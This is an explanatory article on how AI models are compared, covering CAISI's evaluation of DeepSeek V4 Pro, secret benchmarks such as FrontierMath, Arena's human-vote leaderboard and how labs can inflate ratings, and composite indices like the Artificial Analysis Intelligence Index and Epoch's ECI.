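By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI checked this in a May 2026 report. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields and says it chose the benchmarks in advance. Two of them, the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own PortBench, were held-out tests. The ARC-AGI-2 set consists of abstract puzzles, and PortBench requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

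| Field | Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
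| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall rating | | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

DeepSeek's comparison of V4 with Opus 4.6 holds in mathematics, where V4 scored higher on all three tests, and roughly holds in science. It does not hold on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

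The overall ratings come from a method based on item response theory (IRT), which estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. Each of the five fields has equal weight. CAISI used this scale to estimate V4's lag at eight months.

The ratings are easiest to understand as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves 75% of tasks has odds of 3 to 1. According to CAISI, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies them by

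3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

or about 12-fold. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The margins of error on the two ratings allow anything from about 10-fold to 16-fold.

### Saturation, field or contamination

V4 was close to GPT-5.5 on some tests and far behind on others. Percentages are a poor guide to the size of these gaps because they bunch together near 100%. Going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds of success, while going from 50% to 55% raises them by only a fifth. The next table shows GPT-5.5's odds divided by V4's, with 95% intervals where CAISI published the standard errors needed to calculate them in July.

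| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5's odds relative to V4's | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 5.1 | not available |
| PortBench | No | 4.5 | 2.7–7.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | No | 4.4 | not available |
| SMT 2025 | Yes | 3.4 | 1.0–12 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 2.3 | 1.0–5.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 1.5 | 1.1–2.2 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 1.4 | 0.9–2.2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.4–2.8 |

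OTIS-AIME is missing because GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly, which makes its odds infinite. The PortBench figure is approximate because that test gives partial credit. CAISI estimated V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the tasks.

None of these ratios reaches 12, partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. For example, if V4 solves 5% of the hard half of a test and 85% of the easy half, and GPT-5.5 has 12 times its odds on every task, GPT-5.5 solves about 39% of the hard half and 99% of the easy half. Overall, V4 scores 45% and GPT-5.5 scores 69%, which is only a 2.7-fold difference in odds. The rating avoids this shrinkage by comparing the models task by task, but it depends on the statistical model being about right.

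Saturation explains some of the pattern. V4 was only five points behind on GPQA-Diamond, yet the range of odds there overlaps with PortBench's. The mathematics ranges are too wide to tell us much about how the two models compare. Saturation less easily explains the results on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, where V4 scored close to the other model even though both tests left plenty of room below 100%.

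However, unsolvable problems may keep the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified below 100%. If the maximum is 90%, GPT-5.5's odds on the solvable problems are only twice V4's. They would be about four times V4's, much as on PortBench, if all 82 problems that OpenAI judged flawed were unsolvable. That can't be the case, because the maximum would then be about 84%, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview later scored 87% and 90% in CAISI's tests.

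The field a test covers matters at least as much as whether its questions are secret. V4's largest deficit in odds was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. DeepSeek left this test out of its report, along with PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The three test hacking, long programming jobs and abstract puzzles instead of exam-style science and mathematics. A model that is weaker at the kinds of work these three test would show this pattern even without contamination.

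Comparing tests within one field is a better way to look for contamination. CAISI has two software tests, one public and one private, and GPT-5.5's advantage over V4, measured in odds, was three times as large on the private one, which is more than chance would produce. If contamination were the whole cause and had helped only V4, V4 would have solved about one in four SWE-bench Verified problems from memory, and its score without contamination would be about 48% instead of 74%.

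That seems like a lot, and the result depends on which model V4 is compared with. Opus 4.6's odds were 1.3 times V4's on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 times V4's on PortBench. For Opus 4.8, which CAISI tested later, the ratios were 2.4 and 2.0, so its advantage was no larger on the private test. Either GPT-5.5 is unusually good at PortBench, or memory helped Anthropic's models on the public test about as much as it helped V4. OpenAI's findings make the second explanation possible, but these scores are not enough to tell which is correct.

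Besides secrecy, the two tests differ in the size of their tasks. Epoch AI notes that about 90% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and many are small bug fixes. PortBench requires a whole program, and CAISI allowed twice as many tokens for it. A cleaner experiment would use new, private problems of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones. A model that did much worse on the private problems would probably have been relying on memory for the public ones.

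CAISI's results are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made V4 look closer to the frontier than it was across a wider set of tasks, but they do little to show that DeepSeek's scores were more contaminated than other developers' scores.

### Trusting a test that outsiders can't read

Outsiders have to trust whoever runs a secret test. When CAISI published the V4 results, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench, so nobody outside CAISI could judge whether the tasks were fair or the grading was correct.

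CAISI also has a stake in the result. It is part of NIST, a standards institute within the US Commerce Department, and NIST's press release about CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models included a promise that the department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". The department could benefit from a finding that Chinese models are far behind or, if it wanted a larger budget, that they are catching up.

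CAISI's advance commitment to its list of benchmarks is a partial answer. It rules out dropping tests on which V4 did well, but not choosing tests on which a Chinese model seemed likely to do badly. The suite had changed since December 2025, when CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and reported results on eight benchmarks, which did not include the three on which V4 later did worst. CAISI had a good reason to add harder tests, since scores on the older ones were nearing the maximum. Still, a dated public list posted before V4 came out would be more convincing than a statement made with the results.

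CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score for V4 matches DeepSeek's own, so CAISI probably didn't test a badly configured copy, but the match doesn't validate PortBench. Agreement between tests from different sources is better evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government, wrote the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and V4's deficit on them is almost the same as on PortBench. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and V4's weights are free to download, so a sceptic with enough computing power could repeat that part of the evaluation. V4 would still have a large deficit if PortBench were excluded.

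The questions were also not equally secret from all the labs. CAISI ran V4 itself, so DeepSeek never received the questions, but CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. There is no sign that either company kept the questions, but any leak would favour the closed models.

### Who owns the secret questions

FrontierMath is secret from the public and from most labs, but not from OpenAI, which paid for it. The test consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see both problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the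 questions to anyone else.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about these terms. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It received that permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI has since said that it should have been more open with its contributors.

Access would let OpenAI train on the problems or practise on similar ones, an opportunity its competitors lack. One way to check whether this inflated its score is to compare results on the problems it could and couldn't see. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI could see 28 of 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. That is 25% of the hidden problems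 and 11% of the others. If access had inflated the score, the success rate should have been higher on the problems OpenAI could see. With only eight solved problems, though, this comparison could easily miss a modest advantage, and it doesn't cover later models.

Keeping test questions secret can also hide errors in them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors, of which Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so outside mathematicians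 have little chance of finding any errors that are left.

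## Leaderboards based on human votes

Visitors to Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, write their own questions, so there is no fixed list that could leak or contain hidden errors. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't easily sway it. By November 22, 2026, Arena had 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its main text leaderboard.

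### From votes to ratings

A plain count of wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

P(A beats B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together. Arena then converts them to the scale of Elo ratings, familiar from chess. On that scale, a model with a lead of *D* points beats its opponent with probability

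1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in November with a rating of 1,527. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fifth, 20 points behind, so voters who pick a winner should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to it about 53% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 69 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon and should still win 40% of their matchups.

Gaps this small could easily be due to chance. In mid-November, Arena gave the leader 1,526 ± 10 points after 4,273 votes and the runner-up 1,522 ± 5 after 20,779. The 4-point lead had a margin of error of √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11 points. Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the range of places a model could plausibly hold. It was 1 to 3 for both models and 4 to 20 for the model in ninth place.

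For a model whose matches are mostly close, the margin of error after *n* votes is roughly 680/√*n* points. This gives 10.4 and 4.7 points for the top two models, close to Arena's figures. Confirming a 7-point lead would take about 19,000 votes for each model. Leaderboards for a single language or type of question have far fewer votes per model. On LMArena's *Text Arena* for French prompts in December 2025, the first-place model had 179 votes, a margin of error of 47 points and a rank spread of 1 to 38.

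These margins don't account for manipulation. The method estimates all the models' strengths together, so a model's rank can change when people vote on other models or when models are added to the list. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) moved some models up by 15 to 20 places in experiments on about 100,000 public votes. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

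### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Labs can also gain an advantage within the rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a lab with models on the leaderboard. The paper found that some developers tested unreleased variants under code names and published only the score of the version they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in early 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images.

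If a lab submits 10 equally good variants, their measured ratings will differ by chance, and the highest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations of measurement noise above their true level. After 3,000 votes each, one standard deviation is about 6.3 points, so the lab can expect its top rating to be about 10 points too high. The table shows how much too high the top rating will be on average for other numbers of variants and votes.

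| Equally good variants | Expected bonus, in standard deviations | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

An extra ten points would have moved the model in eighth place on November 22 into a tie for third, but would have made little difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 69-point deficit.

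Singh and colleagues' simulations show larger gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's operators object in *Our response* that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores themselves. The objection is fair, because if the variants were equally good, a bonus of 100 points from 10 of them would require ratings based on only about 30 votes each. Arena's estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a little below the table's figure.

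The researchers also ran a real test by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a lab that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

Selection is legitimate when the variants differ in quality. Labs often finish training with several candidates, and asking users which one they prefer is a sensible way to choose. Suppose the true ratings of 10 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise again has a standard deviation of 6.3. The winner should then score about 25 points above the average variant, and about 21 of those points reflect a real difference. Rating the winner only on votes cast after the choice removes the other 4. If the earlier votes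 are kept, the error still shrinks as new votes arrive. A 10-point overestimate from the first 3,000 votes falls to about 1.5 points once the model has 20,000 votes in total.

No number of votes helps if the lab then releases a different model, because the rating describes something customers can't use.

### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick gave an Arena rating of 1,417, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model Meta released. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested model to suit human preferences, in a statement quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2025).

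LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview excerpted by Willison that the released version had no such tuning and therefore ranked "further down". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times of Llama 4's benchmarks in general that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

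In November 2026 the released Maverick was in 260th place, 118 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95th. With that gap, Gemini would win about two contests in three. The gap is only a rough guide to how much the special version had gained, since Arena has changed its method and may now list a later version of Gemini. But it is several times what luck alone could give the best of 27 equally good variants, so most of the gain probably came from tuning the model to please voters.

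### Learning from the voters' questions

Testing on Arena also gives developers data, because a lab that runs its own model receives every question visitors put to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Some labs had more variants on the site, and Arena showed some models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from the small lab Reka. Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

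Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and put it at 40.9%. Much of that dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from other open-weight models. The two groups together make up 38.6%.

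Old questions are useful because visitors repeat some of them. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors, and had an AI model judge the answers. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

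| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain on Arena itself. The researchers point out that rankings on the two have a correlation of 98.6%, but a model trained on Arena's questions might still gain less from human voters than from an AI judge. The large labs' models would probably gain less than this small one did, because those labs already have plenty of conversations from their own chatbots. Still, the experiment shows that a lab can improve on Arena-style questions without increasing its model's knowledge.

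### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test multiple private variants, receive the results in confidence and withdraw a model during testing.

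Other rules have become stricter. If a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. An LMArena policy from 2025 required a similar label only when more than 10 models were in testing at once. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before the public release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one being released, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as the researchers had asked. These changes address the Llama 4 problem fairly well and make any advantage from selecting a variant with a lucky score temporary, but they don't stop a lab from choosing the variant that voters like best.

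Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with the labs it ranks. The company reports annualised revenue of $100 million, and the research firm Sacra thinks early sales came mainly from frontier labs and large enterprises. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check how it calculates the rankings but can't check every vote.

### Preference and capability

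Even a perfectly fair vote measures only which answer people prefer. A visitor who asks for a summary of a long report may not check it for errors, so a confident but wrong answer can win. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that rankings based on preferences favour answers that seem helpful and put only weak pressure on models to be correct, honest or safe.

The site's founders, a research group called LMSYS, measured the effect of presentation in 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. In simplified form, with one feature, the calculation becomes

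log-odds that A wins = *a* − *b* + *c* × (difference in style)

Both *c* and the strengths are estimated from the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, that advantage is counted in *c* rather than in *a* and *b*. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while each of the other features had one of 0.031 or less. Increasing an answer's relative length by one standard deviation had about the same effect as adding 43 points to the model's rating.

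Adjusting for style moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The model in first place stayed there. The two small models had therefore owed much of their position to presentation. But the method can also overcorrect. Showing the steps of a calculation makes an answer longer and often better, and the adjustment may treat some of that improvement as style. Arena now adjusts its main text leaderboard for style by default, and in *Sentiment Control* it tried adjusting for emoji and emotional tone as well.

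Preferences also depend on who votes and how. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also uses votes and adjusts for style. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat ranked first on it in September 2025, while LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from around the same time showed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for first.

Human preferences and measured capability differed widely in late 2026. Google held the top three places on Arena's text leaderboard on November 22, and OpenAI had no model in the top 15. In mid-November, OpenAI's best model was 23rd with 1,485 points, nearly level with Moonshot's best, which had 1,487. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had been second on Artificial Analysis's October index, well ahead of Google's best entry. An analyst who used only Arena would conclude that OpenAI had no lead over Moonshot, whose models did much worse than US models on the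 government institutes' hacking tests.

The leaderboard can also fail to show progress within one lab. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February, had 1,503 points in November, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502. Arena describes the text leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat", and on everyday questions both models may give answers that most visitors find equally good. Differences in long programming jobs or advanced mathematics would rarely affect such votes. In June 2026 Arena added a separate leaderboard for agents, which uses signs of success or failure during real work, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or express disapproval.

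## Combining many benchmarks into one index

A lab that leads in everyday chat can trail on long programming jobs or physics problems, so analysts combine results from many benchmarks to estimate its overall position. Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average, using weights it chooses itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses a statistical fit to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from whatever results are available.

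### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Version 5.0.1, introduced in November 2026, has four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Operates business software | 657 | 5% |
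| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source programs | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific jobs on a command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers |
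| General | HLE-Diamond | Questions testing knowledge and reasoning | 1,000 | 10% |

A total can hide large differences between categories. Raschka (2026) gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. These scores average 26, the same as the official total.

In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Both scored well above 44, the median for models comparable to Astra according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. In November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra took second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

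How much of a gap could be luck? Announcements such as the one for version 4.3 give whole-number totals without a margin of error, but you can estimate the part that comes from the choice of tasks. If benchmark *i* has *n* tasks and a weight of *w* points, and the model passes a share *p* of the tasks, the 95% margin for the total is roughly

1.96 × √(sum over benchmarks of *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

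For a model that passes half the tasks on every benchmark, this gives a margin of about 3 points. The calculation leaves out AA-Briefcase, which has no simple pass rate, and ignores repeated attempts, which would lower the margin a little. The two science benchmarks have a quarter of the weight but contribute about 60% of the variance, because they have 70 and 40 tasks. Even if a task-by-task comparison narrowed the margin, a one-point lead would be very weak evidence.

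Changes in grading can matter about as much. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the AI models that grade answers. Most totals moved by less than a point, but the total for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points.

A benchmark's effect on the index also depends on how its scores are scaled. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With the benchmark's 15% weight, a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 points on the index. If the divisor were 1,000, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points, but the weight shown in the table would still be 15%.

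Scores from different versions of an index aren't comparable. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol 59. In September, it gave them 50 and 47 on version 4.3. An analyst who charted the July and September scores together would see a steep decline, even though the main change was a switch to harder tests.

### The formula behind the ECI

A weighted average needs a score from every model on every benchmark. Most collections of results have large gaps. For the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their formula for a score is

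score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. When the two are equal, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty.

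Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4: WeirdML and ARC-AGI. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model must gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same increase takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near 145, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

The method is related to item response theory (IRT), which CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. IRT usually works with answers to individual questions, but the ECI treats each benchmark as one item because many benchmarks have no published question-level results.

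To see what a score implies about capability, turn the formula round:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Take an invented benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.15.

| Score | Implied capability | Effect of one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 152.7 | +0.3 |
| 80% | 159.2 | +0.4 |
| 90% | 164.6 | +0.8 |
| 96% | 171.2 | +2.0 |

Because of saturation, one extra percentage point moves the capability estimate about seven times as far at 96% as at 60%. On a benchmark with 198 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which corresponds to capabilities from 150.8 to 154.7. At 96%, the margin is less than 3 percentage points, but the capability could be between 167.5 and 179.0. This second range also extends further above the estimate than below it, because a model far above the test's level could also get a near-perfect score.

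### Linking models that took different tests

The ECI can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. Suppose an old model scored 40% on an easy benchmark, a new model scored 40% on a hard one, and a third model scored 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.15, the formula puts the third model about 17 points above the old one and the new model about 12 points above the third. The new model is therefore about 29 points ahead of the old one.

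In practice the slopes are also unknown, but they can be estimated from several models that took both benchmarks. If the gaps between those models, measured in log-odds, are twice as large on the first benchmark as on the second, the first benchmark's slope is twice as steep. The fitting program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

The accuracy of a comparison depends on the results that connect the models. If the third model's 10% should have been 13%, the new model's lead would shrink by 2 points, even though neither of the scores being compared had changed. With dozens of connecting models, one such error would matter much less.

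The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. The predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at zero, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, a model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130.

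### What goes into the ECI

Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the results in the ECI come from developers, who may report only flattering ones. To counter this, it also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, whose results appear whether or not they are flattering. This safeguard is reasonable for a model that many people have tested, but weaker for a new model whose first results come mostly from its developer.

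The fit skips missing results instead of filling them in. Skipping them is fair if they are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done, but labs sometimes leave out fields where their models are weak, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as allowing for guessing. A model with only near-perfect scores would therefore be excluded.

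The ECI uses a model's best results across all settings, so GPT-5.5 has the same ECI at "low" effort as at "xhigh". The Intelligence Index scores each setting separately. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at maximum effort and 45 without reasoning, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. That 12-point gap is larger than the 8 points between the October leader and Google's best entry.

Training aimed at particular benchmarks can also distort the ECI. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this. If so, the index would understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

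The margins of error are wide. These figures are from a table that Epoch AI published in August 2026:

| Model | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |

Fable 5's range is 11 points wide, the same as the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5, which was released ten months earlier, in August 2025. All five ranges extend further up than down, and saturation is probably one reason.

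One model can still be more likely to rank above another when their ranges overlap. If a benchmark turns out to be harder than estimated, every model that did well on it moves up together, and the gaps between them hardly change. In the August table, even GPT-5, which defines 150 on the scale, had a range of 147.3 to 156.3. The method that Epoch AI now describes gives GPT-5 no range and reports 90% intervals for other models relative to the two whose scores are fixed. It draws thousands of plausible solutions, so anyone who runs the public code can count how often one model scores higher than another.

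### Who chooses the weights

The data don't show that coding should make up a quarter of a model's general ability, and different weights can change which model ranks first. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, according to Artificial Analysis. If both totals were exactly 53, doubling that benchmark's weight from 10% to 20% and shrinking the others in proportion would put Astra ahead by 0.8 points. Dropping the benchmark would put Fable 5.1 ahead by the same amount.

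One answer is to publish several sets of weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in real work. The finance index gives 30% to office projects and 25% to business knowledge. Such an index can help a bank choose a supplier, but it helps less in estimating a lab's position at the frontier, because there is no agreed list of jobs on which to base the weights.

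The ECI has no weights set by hand. The fit gives more influence to benchmarks with steep slopes and little noise, and to those on which the model scores near 50%. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimate is roughly proportional to

α² × score × (1 − score) / noise²

A benchmark on which the model scores 96% therefore has about 15% of the influence of an otherwise identical one on which it scores 50%. Benchmarks lose influence as the model saturates them, even if nobody removes them from the index.

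People still choose which benchmarks go into the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though it adds no new questions. They also think their collection probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the index, paid for the paper, and two of its researchers helped to write it. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as an independent product over which Epoch AI has full rights. The code is public, so anyone can remove a benchmark and see whether the order of the labs changes.

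### One ability or several

Both indices describe a model with one number, which makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. They largely do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

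Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for differences between models that a single number misses. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first sum gave similar positive weights to its main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation. The second gave positive weights to agent tasks and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models with the highest values on this second sum were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

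Claudiness was only borderline distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores to find it. Still, Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the ECI's prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better.

There are two possible reasons why one number works as well as it does. Models may have a single underlying ability that helps with everything, or labs may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark results look much the same either way, but Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a lab that stops investing in mathematics could fall behind in that area while its overall index keeps rising.

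The ECI's formula can be extended to give each model a separate value for each of several abilities. Each benchmark then has its own mix of the abilities it requires. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI fitted a version with four abilities. Judging by the benchmarks most closely tied to each, these were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores left out of the fitting more accurately than a version with one ability. But results were available for only 6% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and repeated runs gave conflicting answers unless the researchers added assumptions, such as that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed some older models differently.

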